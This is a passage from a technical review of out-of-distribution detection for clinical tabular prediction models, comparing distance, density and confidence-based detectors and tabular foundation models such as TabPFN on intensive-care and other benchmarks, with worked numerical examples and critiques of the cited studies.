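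$$-\ln p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu) + \text{constant}$$

This density detector is also a distance detector because the only part of its score that differs between rows is a kind of squared distance from the mean.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the same kind of distance to a classifier's activations. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for row $x$, $\mu_k$ the average activations of the training examples in class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class center:

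$$\min_k \,(h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_k)$$

The nearest-neighbor detector scores a new example by its distance to the $k$-th closest training example. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data.

These simple methods work well on many ordinary tables. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) tests detectors trained only on normal rows on ADBench, a collection of tables for outlier detection. A Gaussian mixture model averaged an AUC-ROC of 87.9%, and nearest neighbors averaged 87.1%.

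### A certain prediction for a distant row

Suppose a table has two columns, a patient's average and highest heart rate. Survivors have a mean of 85 in the first column and 110 in the second, with standard deviations of 15 and 20. Patients who died are one standard deviation higher on both. Among patients with the same outcome, the two columns have a correlation of 0.8. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ measured in standard deviations from the typical survivor, the mortality model computes

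$$z = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 2$$

The autoencoder in this example stores one number per row, the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and uses it to rebuild both columns. For three invented patients, the closest training rows are at (2.1, 1.8), (0.5, −0.5) and (3, 2.5).

| Patient | Average heart rate | Highest heart rate | MSP | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
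| A | 115 | 150 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 115 | 70 | 0.88 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| C | 385 | 150 | 0.9999 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 17.0 |

The maximum softmax probability ranks these patients in exactly the wrong order. The model is as uncertain as it can be about patient A, an ordinary sick person, but predicts death with near certainty for patient C, who has an impossible average. The other three scores all rank C as the most unusual and A as the least.

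Patient B's two values are each plausible, but they can't occur together because a person's highest heart rate can't be below their average. B's straight-line distance from the nearest class center is only twice A's, but its Mahalanobis distance is six times A's. This is because the two columns normally rise and fall together, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives extra weight to differences that break such a pattern. An appendix to the 2024 study by Azizmalayeri and colleagues omits the inverse from the formula, presumably by mistake, which would make B look more familiar than A.

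The small autoencoder can miss extreme values. If a patient had an average heart rate of 385 and a highest of 510, both values would be 20 standard deviations above the mean. The autoencoder would still rebuild the row perfectly, whereas the Mahalanobis distance would be 20.

### Results on intensive-care records

Azizmalayeri and colleagues included these detectors in their benchmark. Two others in the table are the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of data around a row with the density around its neighbors, and a normalizing flow, which is trained to transform the data into a bell curve and so gives each row a likelihood. The last two detectors use the activations of a ResNet. All figures are AUC-ROCs.

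| Detector | eICU model, MIMIC-IV patients | MIMIC-IV model, eICU patients | eICU, split by age | MIMIC-IV, split by age | MIMIC-IV, split by care unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 79.4% |
| PPCA | 96.7% | 99.8% | 51.3% | 56.8% | 75.1% |
| LOF | 96.5% | 99.2% | 49.5% | 55.3% | 73.5% |
| Normalizing flow | 100.0% | 87.4% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.9% | 99.7% | 51.6% | 55.4% | 74.0% |
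| Nearest neighbors | 91.2% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% | 57.7% |

The maximum softmax probability of the same kind of ResNet scored 63.6% and 19.5% in the hospital swap. The network's activations therefore differ strongly between the two collections, but its final probabilities do not reveal this difference.

Even 96.5% leaves a fair number of false alarms. To catch 95% of the MIMIC-IV patients, the autoencoder trained on eICU also has to flag 17.5% of ordinary eICU patients. If 1% of a hospital's patients were OOD, about one alarm in 19 would be correct. When the autoencoder is trained on MIMIC-IV and has to detect eICU patients, the false alarm rate is only 0.2%.

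The corruption test also gives sensible results, as detection improves when the factor grows. On eICU, the autoencoder's AUC-ROC rises from 80.5% at a factor of 10 to 88.4% at 100 and 90.0% at 1,000. Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet rises from 74.4% to 88.9% and 91.3% for the same factors. The scores may level off near 90% because multiplying a zero leaves the row unchanged. If a fifth of the rows didn't change and the detector caught all the others, the AUC-ROC would be 90%.

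Distances between activations depend on the network. The transformer predicted deaths best on both collections, but when the researchers trained it on eICU, Mahalanobis distance on its activations scored only 84.1% in the swap.

Modifications developed for images can also make detection worse on clinical tables. RMDS, which was designed to improve near-OOD detection, takes the distance to the nearest class center and subtracts the distance to the center of all the training data. On the ResNet trained on eICU, it scored 45.8% in the swap, compared with 96.9% without the subtraction. With only two overlapping classes, all these centers are probably close together, so the subtraction would cancel most of the distance.

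Mahalanobis++ might have a similar problem. It first scales every activation vector to the same length (*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, 2025), but an unusual length may be the main evidence that a table row is corrupted.

### Why distance leaves the near case open

A distance detector works if the new rows lie where there are few training rows. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out this assumption and reports that such methods do well on far-OOD images but worse on near-OOD ones.

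The age groups don't satisfy this condition. The ID patients are over 70, and a 65-year-old with pneumonia may have almost the same measurements as many of them. Ulmer and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that their autoencoder and PPCA model missed nearly all the withheld groups except newborns. The two models still failed less badly than the classifiers, for instance on elective admissions.

A new group can also look more typical than the ID patients. Suppose a column has the same average in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 among ID patients and 0.5 in the new group. Distance from the average then gives an AUC-ROC of 0.30, because the new patients cluster in the middle of the training data. Flagging patients who are too close to the average instead would help here, but the detector would then miss heart rates of 385.

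The researchers conclude that far-OOD detection appears almost solved and near-OOD detection remains open. The far-OOD claim is less certain, because differences in preprocessing may partly explain why detection succeeded in the swap. Scaling by a factor of 10 also remains hard to detect, although the researchers note that the scaled rows clearly differ from the originals. The best detector in that test reached 84.4% on eICU and 78.4% on MIMIC-IV.

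### Units, irrelevant columns and missing values

Distances between raw values depend on the units. A difference of 10 mg/dL in glucose means very little, but it is numerically 25 times as large as a difference of 0.4 in blood pH, which can separate a healthy patient from a dying one. Standardizing the columns fixes this, and a Mahalanobis distance computed directly on the columns doesn't depend on their units.

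Errors in the training data can distort the scale used for standardization. Suppose 10,000 patients have an average heart rate of 85 with a standard deviation of 15, and one patient's heart rate is then mistakenly recorded as 85,000. The standard deviation rises to about 849, so a later reading of 850 is less than one standard deviation above average. Scaling by the median and the typical deviation from it avoids this problem. Lu and Ishwaran use this scaling for one of the detectors in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*.

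Irrelevant columns add noise to the distance. With 10 independent standardized columns, the squared distance between two random patients averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 9. Moving one patient by five standard deviations in one column adds 25 on average, which is easy to notice. With 588 independent columns, the average is 1,176 and the standard deviation is 69, so an increase of 25 is well within the usual variation. Real clinical columns overlap heavily, so the effect of adding columns differs from this calculation, and an ordinary distance also counts a change in heart rate up to 42 times.

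Missing values, by contrast, reduce distances when the software fills them with averages. If half of a patient's columns are empty, the squared distance from the center of the data falls by about half, and the squared distance to a random training row falls by about a quarter.

The benchmark contains only complete records, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested HI-VAE, an autoencoder designed for incomplete data of mixed types. It scored only 56.7% and 68.8% in the swap and stayed close to 50% in the corruption test.

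### Adding extreme activations to the softmax score

A hospital might prefer to keep its existing softmax detector and repair it. In their 2024 study, Azizmalayeri and colleagues do this by capturing extreme activations (CEA). Their method relies on the fact that a corrupted value often produces enormous activations just before the final layer, even when the resulting probability looks normal. They measure how far the activations exceed a threshold $\tau$:

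$$g(x) = \lVert \max(h(x) - \tau, 0) \rVert_2$$

The corrected novelty score is $f(x) + \lambda g(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the original score. Setting it up takes only ID validation data:

1. Run the validation patients through the network and collect their activations.
2. Take the 99.9th percentile of those values and multiply it by 1.1 to get $\tau$. The researchers avoid the maximum because a single outlier could push the threshold too high.
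3. Set $\lambda$ to the average of $f$ over the validation patients divided by the average of $g$, ignoring the sign.

Suppose the 99.9th percentile is 10, so $\tau$ is 11. An ordinary patient with activations of 2, 5 and 9 has $g = 0$ and keeps the original score. A corrupted row has activations of 14, 3 and 15, which exceed the threshold by 3, 0 and 4, so $g = 5$. If $f$ averages 0.12 on the validation patients and $g$ averages 0.02, then $\lambda = 0.12/0.02 = 6$. The corrupted row's novelty score rises by $\lambda g = 30$, while 1 minus the maximum softmax probability cannot exceed 0.5 with two classes.

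The study reports that CEA raised the AUC-ROC of the maximum softmax probability by an average of 45.6% on corrupted data from five tables, and by 41.1% when eICU and MIMIC-IV served as OOD data for each other. These are almost certainly percentage points rather than relative gains, though the study doesn't specify. In the earlier benchmark, the plain network's AUC-ROC averaged 32.3% when each of the two datasets served as OOD data for the other. A relative gain of 41.1% would raise that only to 45.6%, but the study reports that every corrected detector scored above 50%.

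The correction does what it was designed for, but on eICU it only catches up with a detector that needed no repair. These are the results for corrupted values with a ResNet:

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.9% | 30.6% | 13.2% |
| MSP with CEA | 69.5% | 87.3% | 93.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.8% | 91.7% | 93.6% |

The researchers reply that Mahalanobis distance can fail elsewhere. With a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, and other image datasets used as OOD data, it scored 31.1%, compared with 88.4% for the maximum softmax probability. CEA barely changed either score. A repaired softmax score may be the safer choice if a hospital can't test the alternatives, though that is a weak reason not to test them.

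CEA can't catch an unfamiliar patient whose activations stay below the threshold. The theorem behind it only concerns predictions that approach certainty as an input grows, so it doesn't show that every unfamiliar input produces a large activation. Activations might stay small for a glucose reading of 6 in the wrong unit, or for a patient with a new combination of normal-looking values. The study doesn't test withheld patient groups, and there is little reason to expect CEA to improve detection for them.

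### Choosing a detector for a hospital

Zadorozhny and colleagues wrote guidelines for hospitals that have to choose among such methods. They recommend density detectors over a classifier's own uncertainty. In addition to their warnings about categories and rare outcomes, they suggest several checks:

- **Size of the table.** Kernel density estimates, which add up a small bump around each training row, get much worse as the number of columns grows. Autoencoders and PPCA suffer less because they compress the data. LOF becomes slow with many patients.
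- **Groups the model should reject.** These should include patients outside fixed entry criteria such as age, patients outside criteria that change during a stay such as treatment, and patients with a new disease.
- **Reasons for the flags.** Doctors should look at the ordinary patients with the highest novelty scores and judge whether the columns responsible make clinical sense.
- **Speed.** The detector has to give an answer before someone uses the prediction.

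An autoencoder can show which columns it rebuilt badly. For other detectors, the researchers use SHAP, which divides a score among the columns. Every detector scored a patient in less than 0.2 seconds, but adding SHAP took about 1.8 seconds per patient for an autoencoder or PPCA and 68 seconds for LOF.

On the Amsterdam records, which have 49 continuous columns and 7 categorical ones, a normalizing flow detected both COVID-19 patients and suspected cases with an AUC-ROC above 90%, while an autoencoder and PPCA scored above 70%. These results are much better than those for most withheld groups in the American collections, and they come from the situation that motivates this research.

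The disease may not be the only reason. The public version of the Amsterdam records covers 2003 to 2016, and the COVID-19 records come from a separate project during the pandemic. Changes in equipment, treatment and record-keeping between the two periods could also make the new patients look different. The detection of suspected cases is consistent with this, since some of those patients may not have had COVID-19. Patients without COVID-19 from 2020 would have been a useful control.

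The flow's results also show why the researchers want each hospital to run its own tests. The flow was one of their two most consistent detectors, but it scored 31.8% on the care-unit split in MIMIC-IV. They suspect that flows handle categories poorly, which might partly explain the score. They do not settle how to combine the results when different tests favor different detectors.

### Weighting columns by their importance to the prediction

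Most distance detectors treat an unusual height and an unusual blood pH alike, even if only the pH affects the risk of death. Lu and Ishwaran's OutPro instead compares patients on the columns that matter for the prediction. It uses a random forest, whose trees divide patients by rules such as "heart rate above 120 and pH below 7.2".

1. Train the forest on ID patients with known outcomes.
2. Remove one column's condition from a rule and check how much the outcomes change among the training patients who now satisfy it. Columns that change the outcomes a lot get large weights, and the method drops columns that make little difference.
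3. For a new patient, find the rules that the patient satisfies and loosen them one column at a time. Training patients who often satisfy the loosened rules, across many different columns, become the comparison group.
4. Average the new patient's weighted distance to that group.

One version of the distance between patients $x$ and $z$ is

$$D(x,z) = \sum_{s} w_s\,|x_s - z_s|$$

where $s$ runs over the remaining columns and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. If pH has a weight of 0.7, a gap of four standard deviations in pH adds 2.8 to the distance. The same gap in a column that the method dropped adds nothing.

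Lu and Ishwaran tested OutPro on 61 tables with numerical outcomes, using three kinds of anomaly they had created. OutPro ranked best for broken relationships between columns and for values outside the usual range. Older methods such as LOF did better when the anomalies distorted the tails of a column but mostly stayed within its usual range. Tests with parts of OutPro removed showed that the weights and the choice of columns both helped, and ordinary nearest neighbors on all columns had the worst average rank of the five versions.

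However, the benchmark favors this approach, which concentrates on predictive columns, because the researchers altered only the 10% of columns that best predicted the outcome. They also measured performance by AUPR, so the results are hard to compare with the clinical AUC-ROCs. They didn't test withheld intensive-care groups or a hospital swap.

Their clinical example uses 6,142 patients who had surgery for esophageal cancer. They withheld patients from the training data if they had advanced tumors and cancer in the lymph nodes, and surgeons had removed at least a minimum number of nodes. As they raised that minimum from 0 to 30, the withheld patients looked less unusual, which they interpret as support for removing about 30 nodes. But raising the minimum also returned more patients with the same kind of cancer to the training data, which alone could make the withheld patients look more familiar,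 whether or not removing more nodes helped anyone.

For a mortality model, ignoring columns that seem irrelevant could hide a new disease, because the forest learns which columns matter from patients without it. A blood test that predicted nothing before the outbreak might be the first to change, and OutPro would have dropped it. Lu and Ishwaran also point out that the method can't detect a change in the outcomes alone. If a new disease doubled the risk of death without changing any measurements, every patient's novelty score would stay the same.

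## Foundation models for tables and rows from new sources

All the classifiers described so far learned their parameters from the table they were used on. Developers instead train a tabular foundation model once, usually on synthetic tables, and then keep its parameters fixed. To use TabPFN, the best-known example, a hospital supplies a new patient's row and a table of past patients with known outcomes, called the context. The model then returns class probabilities for the new patient.

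Foundation models for tables now score very well on benchmarks of predictive accuracy. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (2026) tests the uncertainty of four of them on 112 tables and notes that the usual leaderboards give little insight into uncertainty. There is some reason to hope that these models' confidence behaves better than an ordinary network's far from the data, but the evidence is mixed.

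### Predicting from a table without training on it

Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, describe the two stages of a prior-data fitted network, the family to which TabPFN belongs:

1. **Pretraining.** A program generates a huge number of artificial tables, each with its own random rule connecting the columns to the labels. The network learns to predict the hidden labels of some rows from the labeled rows of the same table.
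2. **Use.** The network receives a real table instead of an artificial one, and treats the new patient as a row with a hidden label.

This training makes the network approximate a Bayesian average over possible rules:

$$p(y \mid x, C) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid C)\, d\phi$$

Here $C$ is the context and $\phi$ is a rule that could have produced it. Rules that fit the past patients well get more weight in the average. If those rules disagree about a new patient, the average should be less certain, so a single prediction could include some of the epistemic uncertainty that an ordinary network leaves out.

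However, the average covers only rules that the generator can produce. *When to Trust a PFN* also points out that the labeled and hidden rows of each artificial table come from the same distribution. Pretraining therefore includes no OOD rows.

Later versions of TabPFN add missing values, useless columns and outliers to the artificial tables, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). This should help with clinical data. The MIMIC-III table exceeds both of TabPFN v2's design limits, 500 columns and 10,000 rows, but newer versions accept larger tables.

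### Falling back to the prior

Wu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain what might happen far from the context. Each context row votes for its own label, and its vote counts for less the farther it is from the new row:

$$p(y \mid x; C) = \frac{\alpha \pi_y + \sum_i \beta(\lVert x - x_i \rVert)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]}{\alpha + \sum_i \beta(\lVert x - x_i \rVert)}$$

The weight $\beta$ shrinks to zero with distance, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 for context rows with label $y$ and 0 for the others. The prior $\pi_y$ is the probability of class $y$ before any votes, and $\alpha$ sets how many votes the prior counts as. When $x$ is far from every context row, the votes vanish, which leaves $p(y \mid x; C) = \pi_y$. If the prior matches the class frequencies, the model predicts those frequencies for every distant row. A ReLU network, by contrast, usually becomes more certain with distance.

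Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, the prior risk of death is 13%, and a vote at distance $d$ has weight $e^{-d}$. The table gives the maximum softmax probability for a new patient who has 100 context patients at distance $d$ and no others near enough to matter.

| Distance | All 100 survived | Half of them died |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

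Confidence falls with distance in the first case and rises in the second. With five equally common classes, the fallback would be 0.2, the lowest possible maximum probability, so distant rows would be easy to detect. In mortality prediction, the fallback is 0.87, which is too high for distant rows to be flagged.

*When to Trust a PFN* reaches a similar conclusion from the attention mechanism. Attention weights each context row by its similarity to the new row. If a distant row is about equally dissimilar to all of them, the weights even out and every such row gets the same prediction. The proof covers only one layer of attention, while TabPFN has many, and the paper calls its key assumption an idealization. The assumption seems especially doubtful for corrupted values, because attention computes similarity by multiplication, so an enormous value could concentrate the weight on a few context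 rows. The paper excludes out-of-range values from its scope.

The real models sometimes behave as the formula predicts. On a table of fetal heart recordings, Wu and colleagues found that confidence in correct predictions fell with distance from the context more than twice as steeply for TabPFN as for tree models or an ordinary network. On three other tables (consumer, covertype and dementia), distant rows got higher confidence. Under the formula, confidence can rise with distance where nearby labels are mixed and one class dominates the prior, as in the right-hand column above, but it's unclear whether that happened in these three tables.

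On forest data, how well the maximum softmax probability detects OOD rows depends heavily on the split. In *When to Trust a PFN*, the context rows describe forest between 2,000 and 2,500 meters, and the OOD rows come from above 3,000 meters. TabPFN's accuracy drops from 90.4% to 6.9%, its predictions spread over many classes, and the score detects every batch of OOD rows. Wu and colleagues presumably use the same records for their covertype table, but they withhold a class instead, and the score does much worse than chance.

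### Withholding one class at a time

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested the maximum probability on four tables. They removed each class in turn from the training data, then mixed its rows with an equal number from the remaining classes. They averaged the AUC-ROCs over the classes.

| Model | Eye movements | Contraceptive choice | Red wine | White wine |
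|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.511 | 0.522 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Plain network | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.467 | 0.367 |
| Random forest | 0.509 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The researchers conclude that TabPFN v2 can robustly identify new classes, which seems much too generous. The model has the best average rank of the seven they tested, but most of its scores are close to chance, and the plain network beats it on two tables.

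The 0.667 on white wine may not mean much either. Every wine score, including those of models not shown here, is a rounded multiple of 1/30, which suggests that very few wines were tested. The procedure also seems to turn each confidence into a yes-or-no flag before calculating the AUC-ROC, which would discard most of the ranking.

Uncertain predictions on rows from new classes are not enough to detect those rows. On the eye-movement data, the random forest gave 71.6% of them a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but its AUC-ROC was 0.509, close to chance, presumably because its predictions were about as uncertain for the classes it was trained on.

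### Fourteen tables with new people, sites and periods

Wu and colleagues object that tests like this one split the rows at random, so rows from one person can appear in both the context and the test set. But a deployed model often has to handle people it has no data on. The group's NEO-Tab benchmark, from November 2026, contains 14 tables whose rows belong to identifiable sources, such as people, sites or periods. In each table, the researchers withhold the smallest class with at least 30 rows and use it as OOD data. All the test rows, ID and OOD, come from sources absent from the context.

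A good detector must therefore accept a row from a new person if its class is known and flag any row whose class is unknown. The table shows mean AUC-ROCs with TabPFN v2. The two columns differ only in their ID rows.

| Detector | ID rows split at random | ID rows from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.6% | 56.6% |
| Energy | 67.7% | 58.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | 85.6% | 73.6% |
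| Nearest neighbors, activations | 83.8% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbors, columns | 78.6% | 74.2% |
| CCD (the researchers' own) | 86.5% | 81.8% |

The random split also produces the wrong ranking. Under it, both detectors that use TabPFN's activations do much better than plain nearest-neighbor distance computed on the columns. With new sources, the plain distance does slightly better than one of them and much better than the other.

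On a table of hand gestures, with the same context throughout, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar sources, 0.76 for the withheld gesture, and 0.51 for known gestures from new sources. A threshold of 0.9 would correctly flag a typical row of the withheld gesture, but it would also flag a typical row of a known gesture from a new source. A threshold of 0.6 would flag only the typical row from a new source, which the detector should accept.

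The maximum softmax probability scored between 13% and 24% on four tables (gesture, consumer, covertype and dementia). Nearest-neighbor distance reached 84% to 87% on three of them, so the columns contained evidence of the new class. Wu and colleagues suggest that TabPFN, like the mortality networks, may discard features that don't help it predict the known labels.

Rows from new sources weaken the maximum softmax probability more for foundation models than for models trained on each table. In a controlled comparison, its AUC-ROC fell by 8.5 points for TabPFN v2, 8.6 for TabICLv2 and 9.2 for TabDPT, which are all foundation models. It fell by 5.1 points for CatBoost and 2.1 for TabM, a neural network trained in the ordinary way. These figures measure only the drop in AUC-ROC, so they don't show that CatBoost or TabM detects unknown classes better. They fit the idea that a foundation model's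 confidence partly measures how close a row is to the rows in the model's context.

### How the ID rows change the AUC-ROC

The novelty score is 1 minus the confidence. On the gesture data, its median is 0.02 for ID rows from familiar sources, 0.24 for rows of the unknown class, and 0.49 for ID rows from new sources. If every row scored its group's median, the AUC-ROC would be 1 with ID rows from familiar sources and 0 with ID rows from new sources, although the model and the OOD data would be the same in both cases.

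Test sets that mix the two kinds of ID row fall in between. If a share $s$ of the ID rows comes from new sources,

$$\text{AUC-ROC} = (1-s)\,A_{familiar} + s\,A_{new}$$

where $A_{familiar}$ and $A_{new}$ are the values for each kind alone. Taking the random split as all familiar, a half-and-half mixture would give the maximum softmax probability about 62% on NEO-Tab. A paper that doesn't report $s$ could therefore publish anything from 57% to 68% for the same detector.

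Clinical researchers face the same choice. Some MIMIC-III patients have more than one stay, so a random split of stays could put the same patient in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient prevents this, but every test patient still comes from the same Boston hospital. The measured false alarm rate therefore applies to new patients at that hospital and may greatly underestimate the rate at another. With eICU, researchers could keep whole hospitals out of the training data and use patients from those hospitals as ID examples.

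### Calibrating against sources left out of the context

The detector CCD (context-calibrated detection) relies on being able to change a foundation model's context without retraining the model. When a source is removed from the context, its rows become rows from a new source, and their classes are already known.

1. Divide the sources in the context into at most five groups. Remove one group at a time and score its rows using the rest.
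2. Collect these scores as a reference for how known classes from new sources normally look. Convert each score of a new row into its position within that reference.
3. Compute three distances for the new row: one on all the columns, one only along the directions that separate the known classes, and one on the model's activations.
4. Average the distances, giving less weight to any that consistently ranks removed sources as more or less unusual than familiar ones.
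5. Add the confidence score with a weight $a$, the share of removed rows that still got a confidence above 0.9.

The final score is

$$s(x) = \frac{v(x) + a\,u(x)}{1 + a}$$

where $v$ is the combined distance and $u$ the converted confidence score, both in standard deviations and higher for more unusual rows. Suppose a row is far from the context, with $v = 1.5$, but the model is fairly confident about it, with $u = -0.5$. If confidence usually stays high for new sources, say $a = 0.8$, the final score is 0.61. If it usually collapses and $a = 0.1$, the score is 1.32, because the model's confidence now counts for little.

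On the gesture table, a confidence of 0.51 would be very unusual for a row from a familiar source but should be about average for a row from a removed source, so CCD has no basis for flagging it.

CCD beat a tuned nearest-neighbor detector on 12 of the 14 tables, by 7.4 points on average. On the four tables where confidence failed, CCD scored between 77.4% and 87.4%. Removing the confidence score would lower CCD's average by 3.3 points, so confidence still helps once it is calibrated.

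CCD is far from reliable, however. It scored 48.8% on its worst table, and its FPR95 averaged 50.3%, which means that about half of one group falls on the wrong side of the threshold under either definition of FPR95. When Wu and colleagues withheld the second-smallest class instead of the smallest, CCD's average AUC-ROC dropped to 68.9%, still above the 64.1% for tuned nearest neighbors. The choice of withheld class affected the results more than the choice between these two detectors.

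The reference also assumes that future sources resemble the ones in the context. A hospital using eICU as its context could remove a few hospitals at a time. MIMIC covers only one hospital, so removing some of its patients wouldn't show how patients from a second hospital would score.

### Should a new hospital raise an alarm?

Wu and colleagues measure how strongly a detector reacts to new sources as the probability that it gives an ID row from a new source a higher novelty score than one from a familiar source. They want 50%, which means no systematic reaction. Azizmalayeri and colleagues calculated essentially the same probability when they swapped MIMIC-IV and eICU, but they called it the detection AUC-ROC and wanted 100%. The autoencoder's 99.8% on eICU patients is therefore nearly perfect by their standard, but about as bad as possible by Wu and colleagues' standard.

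The right standard depends on what the flag is for. An alarm on every patient is of little use after a hospital has bought a model, but before the purchase it could be a good reason to check the model on local records. NEO-Tab's standard is harder to defend for a new disease. Under it, a mortality model would have to accept COVID-19 patients as known classes from a new period, even if its predictions for them were terrible.

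*When to Trust a PFN* uses a third standard, under which an alarm is correct only if accuracy has dropped. Two of its tests are clinical. One uses heart patients from Cleveland as context for TabPFN and heart patients from Hungary as test data. The other predicts hospital readmission in people with diabetes, with emergency admissions as context and elective admissions as test data. The thresholds allow false alarms on 5% of ordinary batches. CALD, the study's own detector, briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's predictions on the new batch, then measures how much this changes its predictions on familiar rows.

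| Test data | TabPFN accuracy, before and after | Alarms: MSP | Alarms: Mahalanobis | Alarms: CALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian heart patients | 82.4%, 66.8% | 74% | 100% | 71% |
| Elective diabetes admissions | 88.6%, 90.9% | 36% | 100% | 92% |

The Mahalanobis detector raised an alarm on every batch in both tests. That is correct if the aim is to notice different patients, but if the aim is to notice worse predictions, every alarm in the second row was false. The maximum softmax probability separated the harmful change from the harmless one better than the other two detectors, though its alarm rate on elective patients was still far above the intended 5%.

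These percentages describe batches of 128 patients, and detecting a change in a batch is much easier than recognizing one unusual patient. If the scores follow bell curves and the AUC-ROC for single patients is only 0.60, averaging the scores of 128 independent patients raises it above 0.99. A hospital could use such a test to decide whether a model needs checking, but not which patient's prediction to ignore.

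The study also explains why no detector based on the inputs can fully meet its standard. Let $r$ be how much more common a kind of case is in the new data than in the old, and let $\ell$ be 1 if the model gets that case wrong and 0 otherwise. The drop in accuracy is the average of $(r-1)\ell$ over the old data, so only the cases the model gets wrong contribute. If they make up 10% of the old data and become twice as common, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If elderly patients the model gets right instead replace an equal number of young patients it gets right, the inputs may change just as much, but accuracy stays at 90%. Without outcomes, a detector can't reliably distinguish the two changes.

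Foundation models lose accuracy on new patient groups. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on three tables, including one on high blood lead levels in children. The children in the context and the OOD children came from households at different poverty levels. AUC-ROC on the prediction task fell more on this table than on the tables about credit and voting. The study didn't test whether the models' confidence could serve as a warning.

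NEO-Tab's results are weak evidence about mortality prediction. Some of its tables are medical or biological, but its rules require at least three classes, which excludes a table of deaths and survivals. With two unbalanced classes, the score mostly follows predicted risk, so the average of 56.6% doesn't indicate how well the score would work in intensive care. NEO-Tab's task is closer to that of a diagnostic model with a list of diseases, which has to accept patients from a new hospital but still flag those with a disease that isn't on the list.
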